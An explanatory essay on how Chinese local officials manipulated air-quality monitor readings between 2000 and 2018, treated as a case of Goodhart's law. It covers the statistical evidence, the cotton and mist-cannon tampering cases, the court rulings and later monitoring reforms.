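# Chinese officials' tampering with air-quality monitors as a case of Goodhart's law

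## Air quality as a target for Chinese officials, 2000 to 2015

Between 2016 and 2018, Chinese authorities caught local officials interfering with air-quality monitors. Some had stuffed cotton into air samplers, while others had tampered with other equipment in the monitoring stations or sprayed water around the stations. In each case the officials wanted lower pollution readings, which they could get without making the city's air cleaner. These cases are an unusually literal instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it is used to control or reward people.

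The law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who worked at the Bank of England. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give his original wording, which says that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The better-known version, "when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her version seems to apply to all targets, which Goodhart can hardly have meant, since he advised on the 1989 act that gave New Zealand the first modern inflation target, according to the blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, interprets the law more narrowly, to mean that the regularities are real but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

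In the Chinese case, a monitoring station's reading is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal of clean air for the city's residents. The reading normally tracks air quality, but whether it continues to do so depends on who handles it on its way to the government and what they stand to gain from a low reading.

### The index and the officials

A monitoring station draws in air at one spot and measures the concentration of pollutants in it, in micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³). From June 2000 the environment ministry published a daily Air Pollution Index for major cities. Until 2012 the index was based on sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across). The ministry averaged each pollutant over the day and over the city's stations, converted each average to a scale from 0 to 500, and took the highest of the three results (Chen, Jin and colleagues,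 *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, 2012). For PM10, 150 µg/m³ corresponded to an index of 100 and 350 µg/m³ to an index of 200, so an average of 220 µg/m³ converted to 135.

A day with an index of 100 or lower counted as a "blue sky day", regardless of how the sky looked. One Beijing resident who photographed the sky daily counted 180 blue days in 2009, while the official count was 285. The label reduced a continuous measure to two categories, and the yearly number of blue sky days became a target that cities announced each January and reported as an achievement each December.

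The central government could not check these numbers. Local environmental bureaus collected and reported them, and each bureau was both a branch of the national ministry and part of the local government whose record was at stake. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal, here the central government, delegates a task to agents who have their own interests and know more than it does about what they have done. The central government appoints, promotes and demotes local leaders partly on measured performance. Economic growth weighed most in that judgement, which gave local leaders a reason to report lower pollution rather than slow growth by closing factories.

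Two schemes tied the count of blue sky days to officials' prospects. One awarded the title of "national environmental protection model city". Among other requirements, at least 80% of a city's days in a year had to be blue sky days from 2003, and 85% from 2007. The other scheme was an annual environmental ranking of 113 key cities. Ghanem and Zhang (2014) studied the data from those cities in *Effortless Perfection*, and the 2013 version of their paper gives the scoring rule for 2006 to 2010. A city with automated monitors earned no points for air quality if fewer than 30% of its days were blue sky days, and the full 20 points above 85%. In between, the score was 20 × (p − 30%) / 55%, where p was the share of blue sky days. Within this range, each extra blue sky day was worth about a tenth of a point, and a day at 101 earned the same as a day at 400.

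### The missing days above 100

If officials alter their reports to gain blue sky days, the easiest days to change are those that narrowly miss. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this in the published index for 37 large cities from June 2000 to October 2009, a total of 126,688 daily values. They first counted how often each value occurred and found 1,367 instances of 99, 1,005 of 100, and only 509 of 101.

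If the reports were honest, the number of days at each index value should change gradually on both sides of 100. A city could not hit 100 precisely by cutting pollution, because weather accounts for about 40% of the day-to-day variation in PM10 and the index averages many measurements from several stations. Chen and colleagues compared the count at each value with the average of its two neighbours and found that the difference around 100 was larger than chance would produce.

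The step also appears at 150 µg/m³ when PM10 concentrations are worked back from the index for days on which PM10 was the main pollutant. This check was meant to rule out an innocent explanation, that the conversion from concentration to index, which changes slope at certain values, had put a step into the index where the pollution itself had none.

They then fitted a smooth curve to the counts on each side of 100 and measured the gap between the two curves at 100. The height just above 100 was 46% of the height just below it (converted, like the ratios below, from the paper's log differences). The ratio was 66% for 2000 to 2002 and 38% for 2003 to 2006, when the 80% rule was in force. It was 21% for model cities, counted from the year before their award, and 59% for the other cities.

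For each city, Chen and colleagues calculated how many more blue sky days it needed as of 30 September and divided that by the days left in the year. In the year a city won the award, a rise in this "pressure" from 10% to 60% made it 6.2 percentage points more likely to report PM10 just under the line on any day of the last quarter, and 3.0 points less likely to report it just over. These are big effects, since only 5.9% of all days fell just under the line and 2.3% just over. The link with pressure faded after a city won the award, and as far as Chen and colleagues could tell, no city had ever lost the award. But the step at 100 was as large after the award as before, so the award cannot have been the only motive.

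The index still contained useful information about air pollution. Chen and colleagues checked it against two measures that were not used to judge officials: visibility, as recorded by weather stations, and aerosol optical depth, a satellite measure of how much particles in the air block sunlight. Neither had a comparable step where the index crossed 100. Both followed the index closely, and a 1% higher index went with visibility about 0.4% lower and optical depth about 0.4% higher. The relationship would have weakened near 100 if officials had been inventing borderline figures at random, but it did not. It would have stayed intact if they had shifted figures in an orderly way, reporting 105 as 100 and 104 as 99. It would also have stayed intact if they had understated every figure by the same proportion, since a correlation measures whether two series move together, not whether one of them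 is too low throughout.

Ghanem and Zhang obtained the confidential daily concentrations behind the index from the national monitoring centre, for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010, so they could test each pollutant directly instead of working back from a published score. About half of the cities had a suspicious discontinuity in their PM10 readings at the blue-sky threshold. Ghanem and Zhang found no such discontinuity for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom determined whether a day counted as a blue-sky day. They also matched pairs of similar cities and compared their reports under the same weather. The anomalies tended to appear on days with high visibility and little wind, when residents would have had the least reason to doubt a good reading.

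They considered the objection that cities had really cut pollution for a few days, for instance by shutting factories near the end of the year. They answered that such measures would increase the number of days below the threshold, but that nobody can control air quality precisely enough to produce a sharp break right at it. They still called their results "suggestive", and noted that their test would miss a city that subtracted a fixed amount from every reading. They thought one likely method of manipulation was to discard the worst hours and blame faulty equipment, since a valid daily average for PM10 needed only 12 hours of data. A follow-up paper, *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020), estimated that between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue sky days were manipulated each year.

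### Automatic reporting, 2012 to 2014

Public distrust had been growing since 2008, when the US embassy in Beijing began posting hourly readings of PM2.5, the finer particles up to 2.5 micrometres across. The embassy's figures were usually worse than the official ones. In 2012 the government revised its air-quality standards, replaced the old index with a stricter one that included PM2.5, ozone and carbon monoxide, and started building a national network of automatic stations. According to slides published by Development Asia (2022), the action plan for 2013 to 2017 called for a 10% cut in PM10 nationwide and for cuts in PM2.5 of 25% in the Beijing region, 20% in the Yangtze delta and 15% in the Pearl River delta. Because the targets were now based on concentrations, officials had a reason to want lower readings on all days instead of mainly on days when the index was near 100.

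The central government ordered cities to switch to the network in three waves: 74 cities with 496 stations by 1 January 2013, another 116 with 449 stations by 1 January 2014, and the remaining 177, with 552 new stations, by November 2014. The instruments and method for measuring PM10 stayed the same. Local bureaus had previously gathered the readings and passed them up without outside checks. Now each station sent its readings to the central government in real time, the public could see them hour by hour, and the system raised an alert when readings from neighbouring stations were inconsistent. A daily PM10 average also required 20 hours of readings instead of 12, and an annual average required 324 days instead of 60.

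Because the instruments stayed the same, the switch to automation can be used to test the earlier reports. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) did this in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, using data from 654 stations in 123 cities and a method called regression discontinuity. The method compares observations just before and just after a cut-off, here the day a city automated, and assumes that everything else changes smoothly across it. A city's air has no reason to worsen abruptly on that day, so honest reports should stay at about the same level. Greenstone and colleagues fitted one trend to the readings before the switch and another to those after it, giving most weight to the days closest to it and adjusting for weather, season and station. They then measured the gap between the two trends at the cut-off.

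Reported PM10 jumped by 35% immediately after monitoring was automated, and the increase lasted. In their 2020 working paper, Greenstone and colleagues report a jump of about 35 µg/m³ and express it as a percentage of the average after automation, 99.5 µg/m³. The percentage would be larger if calculated from the lower figures that cities had reported before. Neither aerosol optical depth nor readings from monitors at US consulates showed a jump.

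The working paper considers several other explanations for the jump. Cities could automate before their deadline and might have chosen a convenient season, so Greenstone and colleagues separately analysed the 84 that switched on the deadline and found a larger jump, of 57 µg/m³. To check whether the rise was a temporary winter effect, they compared first-wave cities with second-wave cities that had not yet automated. The gap persisted through the following year, at 24% to 32%. Stricter rules on missing data could not have produced the jump by themselves. Reported levels of the pollutants that rarely determined the index changed little, with a 6% rise for nitrogen dioxide and no significant change for sulphur dioxide. It seems that officials had understated the figure on which the government judged them and left the others largely unaltered.

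Greenstone and colleagues could estimate a separate jump for each of the 74 cities whose data had no long gap before the switch. The jump was positive and statistically significant in 33 of them, where chance alone would have produced about two. In 12 cities it exceeded 75 µg/m³, half of the old blue sky limit. *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article, also reports 33 cities and gives an average jump per city of 28.2 µg/m³, compared with 28.9 in the working paper. An independent check by Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results. It found a break in the satellite data for one subsample, which was too small to matter, and none in the full sample.

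Poorer cities and dirtier cities understated their pollution more. Ghanem and Zhang, by contrast, found stronger evidence of manipulation in richer cities, but the two studies measure different things. Ghanem and Zhang's statistic reflects how confident one can be that a step exists at a single threshold, while the automation study measures the size of the understatement at any level of pollution. If a poor and heavily polluted city took a third off every reading, the automation study would reveal it, but Ghanem and Zhang's test could miss it. The automation result is more serious for anyone using Chinese pollution data from before 2013, because it shows that the problem was not confined to days near the threshold.

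All these findings are inferred from statistical patterns, which do not identify who changed a figure and give only indirect hints of how. Regulators told Greenstone and colleagues that the typical methods were selective reporting and deliberate misreporting. Spraying water in front of a monitor made the news, but was perhaps less common in routine reporting. Real-time transmission removed most of the opportunity for both typical methods, because a bureau could no longer omit a bad afternoon or enter a lower number before the central government saw the reading.

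Automation did not guarantee that the air entering the instrument was representative of the city's air. Local governments also kept control of the stations until a later reform handed them to private firms. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes that reform. After automation, an official who wanted a lower reading had to act before the measurement, either by interfering with the instrument and its intake, as in the Xi'an and Linfen cases, or by changing the air just around the station.

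## Cotton, water spray and the criminal cases, 2016 to 2018

### Cotton in the samplers at Xi'an

The best-documented case of officials interfering before the measurement comes from Chang'an, a district of Xi'an in northwestern China. InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, has published a summary of the court's judgment. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) adds details from the trial papers, which a court archive put online in January 2018.

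The Chang'an station was one of 13 state-controlled stations in Xi'an and sent its readings to the national monitoring centre every hour. The environment ministry had hired a company from Wuhan to maintain it, and nobody could enter without authorisation. On 4 February 2016 the station moved to the roof of a university building. Li Sen, who headed the district's air-quality monitoring unit, used the move to get the key and memorise the password to the monitors. Police sources told China Daily that he had copied the key, while a local newspaper reported that he had kept one, according to Sixth Tone's *Xian Air Quality Station Accused of Tampering With Sensors*.

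Cotton in a sampler's intake catches particles before they reach the instrument. Li stuffed cotton padding into the samplers 12 times between 5 February and 6 March, and three subordinates did so another 12 times on his instructions. Caixin puts the total at 28 but doesn't account for the other four. The officials seem to have acted when the readings looked bad. On the morning of 6 March, for example, Li noticed a high PM10 level, called an employee to his office and gave him some padding. Investigators later found ten cotton face masks in the office, five of them cut into pieces, and Li confessed.

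Li told the court that the order came from He Limin, director of the district's environmental protection bureau, who wanted his staff "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings". Li said the pressure began in April 2015. Li also said that he had sent the director a photograph of a sampling device and explained how to tamper with it, and that the director had tacitly agreed.

Four of the five defendants admitted the charges. The director, He Limin, argued that he was not guilty because he had only acquiesced in the interference. The court found that he had known what the others were doing, had done nothing to stop them and had asked Li to lower the pollution index. On 15 June 2017 it sentenced Li to 22 months in prison and He Limin to 19. The other three defendants, who had all handled the cotton, received shorter terms. Zhang Bo, who had entered the station with Li, got 16 months,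 and two other employees, both also surnamed Zhang, got 15 months each.

Two more officials went to prison over a separate case in Yanliang, another district of Xi'an. Zhang Feng, who ran the district's monitoring stations, told the court that he had driven to a station on the afternoon of 22 February 2016, carried two sampling devices to a spot the security cameras did not cover, and stuffed them with cotton balls three centimetres wide. He received 19 months, and Tang Shixing, the head of the district's environmental bureau, received 17. Shepherd's *Chinese court jails seven for falsifying pollution data* cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that both bureau heads had stuffed cotton into the monitors themselves. But InforMEA's brief attributes the cotton in Chang'an to Li and the three Zhangs, not to He Limin.

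Some published dates for the Chang'an case are wrong. At one point the brief dates the break-ins to between March and June 2016, but the abnormal readings it lists run from 18 February to 6 March. Two later press reports say the cotton was used in October 2016, but that was when police detained the officials and the public first heard of the case.

### Detection by comparison with neighbouring stations

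The national monitoring centre noticed unusually low figures from Chang'an during an audit on 5 March 2016. A low reading alone may just mean that the air is clean. But stations a few kilometres apart share the same weather and much of the same smog, so their readings tend to rise and fall together. Cotton lowers the readings only at the station where it is used, so they stand out from those of neighbouring stations.

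The court used the evening of 5 March as an example. Between 7 p.m. and 10 p.m., PM10 at the Chang'an station fell from 361 to 213 µg/m³, a drop of 41%, while the average at nearby stations rose from 316 to 361, or 14%. If PM10 at Chang'an had risen by the same proportion, it would have reached about 412 (361 × 361/316). The station reported about 52% of that.

This estimate assumes that Chang'an would have stayed as far above its neighbours as it was at 7 p.m. On the more cautious assumption that its air was only as dirty as theirs by 10 p.m., the station showed 59% of the true level. The percentage was the same at 4 p.m. the next day, 6 March, when the station read 188 and its neighbours 318. An hour later Chang'an had risen to 426 while the others had fallen to 310, and by 7 p.m. the readings were 309 and 304. This sequence would fit someone removing the cotton, although the brief does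 not report this or explain why Chang'an temporarily rose so far above its neighbours.

The gap was wider still in Yanliang, where the station reported PM2.5 of about 15 µg/m³ at 1 p.m. on 24 February 2016, two days after Zhang Feng's visit. Readings at other sites in the district were more than four times as high, according to a ministry document that Caixin found among the court papers.

Economists studying the old index had needed years of data to find a pattern, and the pattern could not show who had changed which figure. With hourly readings from several stations, the centre could pick out one station on one evening. The Chang'an officials made this easier by repeatedly starting and stopping their tampering. A gap between stations that opens within three hours is much harder to explain than a constant one, which attracts little suspicion because some stations always read lower than others,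 being in a park or far from traffic.

On Li's instructions, two employees entered the station on 7 and 9 March and deleted the surveillance footage to get rid of evidence. They could not delete the readings, which the centre had already received and published.

The government judged officials on average readings, and the cotton probably lowered the district's average far more than the city's. The court listed three periods of abnormal PM10 readings, totalling 150 hours, or about a fifth of the month from 5 February to 6 March. If the cotton removed 40% of the particles throughout those periods, it lowered the station's average for that month by about 8%, and by more if the officials chose the dirtiest hours. That is a large gain for the district compared with the national plan's target of a 10% cut in PM10 over several years. The effect on the average for Xi'an as a whole was probably below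 1%, since Chang'an was one of 13 stations. *China Fraud Case Raises Smog Suspicions* (Lelyveld, 2016) quotes a China Daily report that the officials wanted better readings for the district to avoid punishment, which is consistent with this estimate.

The ministry still used the false readings in its national air-quality rankings of 74 cities for February, March and the first quarter of 2016, and reported the rankings to the State Council, China's cabinet. The ministry cannot have finished the quarterly ranking before the end of March, more than three weeks after the audit.

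### Why cotton counted as damage to a computer system

The ministry had already banned this conduct in its *环境监测数据弄虚作假行为判定及处理办法*, measures for identifying and punishing falsified monitoring data, which took effect on 1 January 2016, a month before the Chang'an station moved. The second of the 14 ways of altering data listed in Article 4 is interfering with a sampling inlet or its immediate surroundings by covering, blocking or spraying, which covers both cotton and water. Under Article 11, if falsified data affect the rankings under the national air plan, the ministry is to calculate the ranking from the highest concentration on record for the day or month concerned, so a city caught cheating would do worse than if it had reported honestly. The officials themselves, however, mainly face referral to the bodies that appoint or discipline them.

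In December 2016, the Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate, China's top prosecuting office, released a judicial interpretation that made it easier to punish data fraud as a crime, effective 1 January 2017. Such interpretations bind judges in their reading of statutes, according to the court's *Environmental and Resources Adjudication in China* (2017). Until then, the authorities had usually imposed administrative penalties for false data, according to *Court applies criminal law to data fraud* (Zheng and Cao, 2016). Under the new rules, if a polluter falsified monitoring data, courts could convict it of an environmental crime regardless of how much it had discharged. That removed a practical obstacle, because polluted air moves away before anyone can collect evidence.

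An official who blocks a public monitor does not discharge pollutants, so the interpretation places this conduct under a different offence. Article 286 of the Criminal Law makes it a crime to interfere with the functions of a computer information system in breach of state regulations, if the system cannot operate normally as a result and the consequences are serious. Under Article 10(1) of the interpretation, this crime includes interfering with the sampling of an environmental monitoring system and thereby severely distorting its data.

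The Xi'an court found that the defendants had breached state regulations, including the Environmental Protection Law, which forbids altering monitoring data or telling others to do so. It counted the station as a computer information system because an earlier interpretation defines such systems as any that process data automatically, including automated equipment. It found that the sampler was an integral part of that system, and that the system malfunctioned because cotton disturbed the flow of air through the sampler and distorted the data. For the element of serious consequences, the court cited the repeated interference, the abnormal readings, their publication in real time and their use in the national rankings.

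The interpretation came into force almost ten months after the last abnormal reading. The court applied it anyway, presumably because an interpretation explains an existing article of the law and does not create a new crime.

On 25 December 2018 the Supreme People's Court released the judgment as Guiding Case No. 104, one of five cybercrime cases meant to guide lower courts. The court's *SPC releases guiding cases on cyber crimes* (2018) says that people who hinder sampling equipment and so cause inaccurate data collection may be guilty of destroying a computer information system. In China Daily's *Chinese courts hearing more cybersecurity cases* (2018), a court official calls the case the first of its kind. The article describes the defendants as "hacking" the monitoring systems, though they had used a key, a password and cut-up face masks.

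Some Chinese lawyers think the offence does not fit these cases. In *环境监测中干扰采样行为的刑法定性*, an article on how criminal law should classify interference with sampling, Jiang Su (2024) argues that Article 286 protects the normal operation of computer systems, which physical interference with sampling does not disrupt. On this view, the courts have confused a system's failure to serve its purpose with an inability to run. The station in Chang'an kept measuring, calculating and transmitting on schedule, although the air it sampled had been filtered. Jiang also objects that judges have let an interpretation override the statute, against the principle that nobody may be punished without a law.

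Whether a blocked inlet is a fault in the system depends on whether the system includes the inlet, as the court held. Jiang is right that nothing stopped working if the system is only the computer and its software. The court's definition makes more sense for a monitoring station, whose only function is to measure the air outside. But it greatly stretches an offence written for computers, and a separate offence of falsifying public monitoring data would have avoided this problem.

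### Six stations in Linfen

The prison terms in Xi'an did not stop the tampering in Linfen, a city in the coal province of Shanxi. Sulphur dioxide there exceeded 1,000 µg/m³ four times in January 2017, and the ministry summoned the city's government that month over its air pollution. *China to get tough with environmental data manipulation* (Zou, 2018) reports that in March Zhang Wenqing, then head of the city's environmental protection bureau, ordered an official to find ways to "beautify" the data. The tampering began in April, two months before the Xi'an verdict, and continued for nine months after it.

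The Linfen operation was better organised. Participants were promised 3,000 yuan a month (about $460) and given masks, hats, helmets and gloves to hide their identity. They interfered with six stations between April 2017 and March 2018. Zou and China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data* both report more than 100 incidents, while Shine's *North China city criticized for environmental offenses* reports "nearly 100".

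In March 2018 the national monitoring centre reported abnormal data from Linfen, and the ministry sent inspectors. On 30 May a court in Jinzhong, also in Shanxi, convicted 16 people of damaging a computer information system, the same offence as in Xi'an. Five, including Zhang Wenqing, received prison sentences of six months to two years, and the other 11 received four to six months in a detention house.

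The ministry called the resulting data severely inaccurate. None of these three reports gives a figure for the distortion or describes what the helpers did to the monitors. The Linfen convictions therefore establish the fraud but not its approximate size, which is known for the Xi'an case.

Comparing neighbouring stations can expose tampering only if some of their readings are accurate. Shine describes the six stations as the city's six, which suggests that the officials had tampered with all of them. If they lowered the readings together, the stations' readings would still have agreed with one another. That may be one reason the scheme lasted almost a year, compared with a month in Chang'an. However, the centre could still have compared Linfen with other cities.

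In August 2018 the ministry summoned Linfen's mayor. It criticised the city's leaders for failing to set up safeguards even though the authorities had already detained someone for interfering with monitoring there. By then Linfen had announced that it would put up warning signs and allow only staff within 20 metres of a station. The city ranked last for air quality among 169 cities in the first half of the year.

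### Mist cannons

A 20-metre limit does little against a mist cannon, a machine, usually mounted on a truck, that sprays fine droplets to bring down dust. Some cities in northern China had used these machines since 2014 on smoggy days and around construction sites. On 14 January 2018 the ministry announced that officials in two cities had used them to lower the readings of monitoring stations. According to *Cities used cannons to improve air quality data* (Zheng, 2018), the spraying took place in September and October 2017 in Xinyu, in Jiangxi province, and Xinyang, in Henan. The ministry said local leaders in Xinyu "felt great pressure about the air quality assessment" and used the cannons to get a better result.

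Shizuishan, in the northwestern region of Ningxia, attracted more attention because freezing weather made the spraying visible. The monitoring station stood on the roof of the city's environmental protection bureau. *Frozen water offers evidence of deception* (Zheng, 2018) reports that a truck-mounted mist cannon sprayed the air around it from 2 to 5 December 2017. The water ran down the seven-storey building and froze. When photographs of the ice-covered walls spread online in January, a bureau employee blamed broken water pipes, according to Sixth Tone's *Officials Try to Water Down Air Pollution, Freeze Building*. The regional authorities had already acknowledged the spraying. They called the truck's deployment "irregular" and said that it had obstructed normal monitoring.

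Two further cases came from the southern province of Hunan. During smog in late November 2017, the city of Shaoyang sent out two trucks meant to control dust across the city, but the drivers concentrated on the area near two monitoring stations. In Changde, mist cannons operated near a station twice on 15 January 2018, the day after the ministry publicised the cases in Xinyu and Xinyang. Caixin's *What Bad Air?* (2018) takes both accounts from the provincial environmental department, which did not say how much the readings had changed.

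The ministry gave no such figure for Xinyu and Xinyang either. The closest measure is an engineers' estimate, which Sixth Tone takes from China Daily, that mist cannons can reduce PM10 by 20% and PM2.5 by 5%. That would lower a PM10 reading of 200 µg/m³ by 40, about half the proportional reduction that the cotton achieved. Although the estimated effect on PM2.5 is small, Peng Yingdeng, a researcher on urban pollution control, told Caixin that spraying could distort readings significantly, since dust makes up 10% to 20% of PM2.5 in southern provinces. Nobody seems to have published readings from before and after a station was sprayed, so these figures indicate only the possible effect of spraying, not its actual effect in any of the five cities.

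The punishments were far lighter than in Xi'an and Linfen. Caixin's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018) reports that the officials in charge of the industrial park in Xinyu received warnings and demerit points that would count against their promotion, and that the driver lost his job. Zheng adds that those punished included the heads of environmental protection in Xinyu and Xinyang, and that the measures included public self-criticism. In Shizuishan, the director and deputy director of the sanitation station that ran the trucks received public warnings. The Hunan authorities announced no penalties at the time.

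None of these reports explains why the spraying cases stayed out of the criminal courts, but the law suggests some reasons. Prosecutors had to show that interference with sampling had severely distorted the data, and a 5% or 20% effect is harder to prove than a reading cut almost in half. Intent is also harder to establish, because trucks may spray a smoggy street for legitimate reasons, while nobody has an innocent reason to put cotton in a sampler. The mist also removed some pollution from the air at the intake, so a reading could be accurate for that spot but misleading about the city. None of this mattered for administrative purposes. According to Zheng, the ministry quoted an unnamed monitoring official as saying that interference was illegal "whether these vehicles were assigned to do it on purpose or not".

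The ministry admitted in January 2018 that the repeated cases reflected a lack of effective punishment. Wang Canfa, a professor of environmental law, agreed and called for more specific provisions on the crime. Peng doubted that punishment would be enough and expected the violations to continue unless the government changed how it assessed officials, for example by also letting residents rate their work.

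The ministry's 2016 rule had dealt with a small part of that problem. Under Article 6 of the *环境监测数据弄虚作假行为判定及处理办法*, an official instigates fraud by making air-quality targets or rankings part of monitoring staff's job assessments in order to influence the data. The government could still assess the official on the same readings.

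## Gaming and real improvement since 2016

### Private operators for the stations

Besides punishing tampering, the ministry took the stations away from the city environmental bureaus, which still ran them after automation. In October 2015 the national monitoring centre invited private firms to bid to operate and maintain nearly all state-controlled stations from 2016 to 2018. Fisman and colleagues describe the arrangement in the February 2026 version of their paper. The centre grouped the cities into twelve lots and awarded two to each of six firms, all major suppliers of monitoring equipment. The firms took over the stations during the first nine months of 2016.

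The ministry expected this to stop local interference for several reasons. It paid all the operating costs itself, so the firms did not depend on the cities for that money. Each lot usually combined cities from several distant provinces, which made it harder for a firm to form close ties with local officials. No firm ran stations in the city where it was registered. Most provinces had two operators, probably so that the centre could compare neighbouring cities run by different firms. But the rules still allowed firms to sell other services to the cities whose stations they ran. Cities needed someone to equip and maintain their own monitoring stations, which are outside the national network.

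The Linfen tampering happened after the handover. Lin Yang, an economist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), summarised the case in May 2026 in conference comments on Fisman and colleagues. One of the six firms ran the Linfen stations, and some of its staff were among the 16 people detained. Participants blocked sampling inlets, sprayed water on the sensors, blew air at the inlets with electric fans, and switched the equipment off and on at night. Yang says the tampering lowered readings by 30% to 50%, about the same as in Xi'an, but does not explain how this was measured. The authorities revoked the firm's qualification, fined it and put it on an industry blacklist.

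### Contracts with the operator

Cities might also win over their station operators by giving them business, which is a less visible problem. To look for this, Fisman and colleagues collected 431 contracts that local environmental bureaus awarded to the six firms between 2015 and 2018. They called a contract "related" if it went to the firm that ran the city's own state-controlled stations.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Each observation is a pair of one city and one firm. The comparison cancels out growth shared by all six firms, such as from cities buying more monitoring services after 2015, and isolates any extra business that went to a city's own operator. The main sample contains only pairs that signed at least one contract in the four years. In 2015, such a pair had a 12.5% chance of signing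 a contract in a given quarter. After the reform, the chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for a city's own operator than for the other firms.

The increase began abruptly at the start of 2016 and came from cities whose party secretary, the top local official, was 57 or younger at the National People's Congress of March 2018. Older secretaries had little prospect of promotion, because officials at this level retire at 60 and need at least three years left to take a new post. Convenience alone does not easily explain this pattern, because a convenient supplier would be as useful to a secretary of 58 as to one of 57.

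Fisman and colleagues then compared pollution before and after a city's first related contract, adjusting for weather and for trends in the city and province. Reported PM2.5, PM10 and the overall air quality index fell by 3.3% to 5%. In slides from May 2026, they put the fall in PM2.5 at 6%. Satellite estimates of PM2.5 within 10 kilometres of the stations changed by only 0.1%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so a real improvement could still account for part of the reported fall.

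Rain normally lowers the readings by washing particles out of the air, but it lowered them less after a city signed a related contract. This hints that the method was to spray water around the stations, which would leave fewer particles for the rain to remove.

These results do not show directly that anyone tampered with a station or that a city and a firm had an agreement. Yang points out that a city might hire the firm it already deals with because it is easier and perhaps cheaper. Fisman and colleagues reply that convenience would not explain why the readings fell but the satellite estimates did not. They also compared these cities with others that had signed a contract at the same time with one of the six firms, but not with their own operator. The estimated fall in reported pollution was even larger in this comparison.

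Yang's objection to the satellite evidence is harder to answer. If a city moves polluting activity from within 3 kilometres of a station to between 3 and 10 kilometres away, the station's reading falls but the average over a 10-kilometre radius stays the same. Tampering would produce the same pattern. Fisman and colleagues also checked aerosol optical depth within 5 kilometres, and Yang wants them to extend this check to other distances. She also doubts that a firm would risk its contract with the central government for local contracts worth little.

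The evidence on penalties is mixed too. After a related contract, the chance that a polluting factory within 15 kilometres of a station received an air pollution penalty in a given quarter fell by 2.2 percentage points relative to factories 30 to 45 kilometres away, a large difference given that the average chance was about 3%. Fisman and colleagues suggest that lower readings allowed cities to go easier on the big factories near stations. But in the same estimate, the chance of a penalty rose by 1.8 points for the distant factories, so it fell by only about 0.4 points for the nearby ones. Most of the gap came from stricter enforcement far from the stations, and Yang asks why officials who could get false readings would tighten enforcement there.

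An earlier study, Axbard and Deng's *Informed Enforcement* (2020), was more favourable to the reform. It examined the 177 smaller cities that joined the national network in January 2015, and tested how closely station readings followed satellite data. Before the private firms took over, an increase of 0.1 in satellite-measured optical depth went with a rise of about 2.9% in reported PM2.5. Afterwards it went with a rise of about 4.1%, as one would expect if officials were hiding less pollution. The relationship did not change significantly at "background" stations, which stand in scenic areas outside the city and do not count in officials' assessments. Axbard and Deng are cautious about this result, because all the stations were handed over at around the same time and the estimates for the background stations are imprecise.

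Both studies could be right. Axbard and Deng measured an average change across all their cities, while the later fall in readings concerns only cities that signed related contracts. Of the cities that did business with any of the six firms, 39% had such a contract at some point. Axbard and Deng's test would also miss an operator who lowered every reading by the same percentage. Yang thinks the reform helped by making manipulation more expensive. A bureau that could once tamper with its own station for free now had to award a real contract.

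### Cleaning the air near the stations

Yang's objection about relocated pollution relates to her own research. A city can lower its readings without tampering by concentrating its efforts on the air around the stations. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, found that cities did this after the stations were automated. They used satellite-derived PM2.5 data covering all of China from 2008 to 2017 to compare small areas near stations with those farther away. Pollution in both had followed similar trends before automation. Afterwards, pollution within 3 kilometres of a station was 3.2% lower relative to the unmonitored areas. Automation's effect on cities as a whole was small and statistically insignificant.

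In a policy summary, *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) report finding 121 government documents from 72 cities that set out special measures near monitoring stations, such as limits on coal use and traffic. Satellite heat data showed that the probability of industrial activity within 3 kilometres of a station fell 10.1% relative to unmonitored areas. Humidity near stations rose, which is consistent with spraying, though the spraying may have been ordinary dust control. The gap between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities with a history of data manipulation. Some cities that could no longer alter the data seem to have cleaned the air around the monitors instead.

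Axbard and Deng also found that officials concentrated on the areas near stations, but that the whole city benefited. They matched about 55,000 enforcement records from 2010 to 2017 to factory locations. Once a station opened, a factory within 10 kilometres became 0.78 percentage points more likely to face action over air pollution in a given year than one farther away. The average likelihood was 1.3%, so this was an increase of about 60%. The actions included fines, orders to replace equipment and suspensions of production, and major polluters received the strictest treatment.

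To measure the effect on whole cities, Axbard and Deng compared cities that had received different numbers of stations. A government rule set the minimum number according to a city's population and built-up area. Each additional station reduced optical depth across the city by about 3% and increased the number of factories facing enforcement by 13% to 19%. Cities just above a size threshold in the rule received more stations than cities just below it, and comparing the two groups showed a similar reduction in pollution per additional station. The published version, *Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2024), also concludes that monitoring reduced total pollution.

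The two studies estimate different effects, which may be why their citywide results seem to disagree. Yang and colleagues estimate what happened when a city's stations became automatic, using all three waves of cities, many of which already had older monitoring. Axbard and Deng estimate the effect of an extra station in smaller cities that had no monitoring before. Their data also suggest how both results could hold. Optical depth hardly changed after 2015 in cities that the rule assigned only one station, and it fell most in cities assigned the largest number. A city with one station can improve its reading by cleaning up a single neighbourhood. In a city with six, many more factories are near a station, so cleaning up around every station comes closer to cleaning up the whole city.

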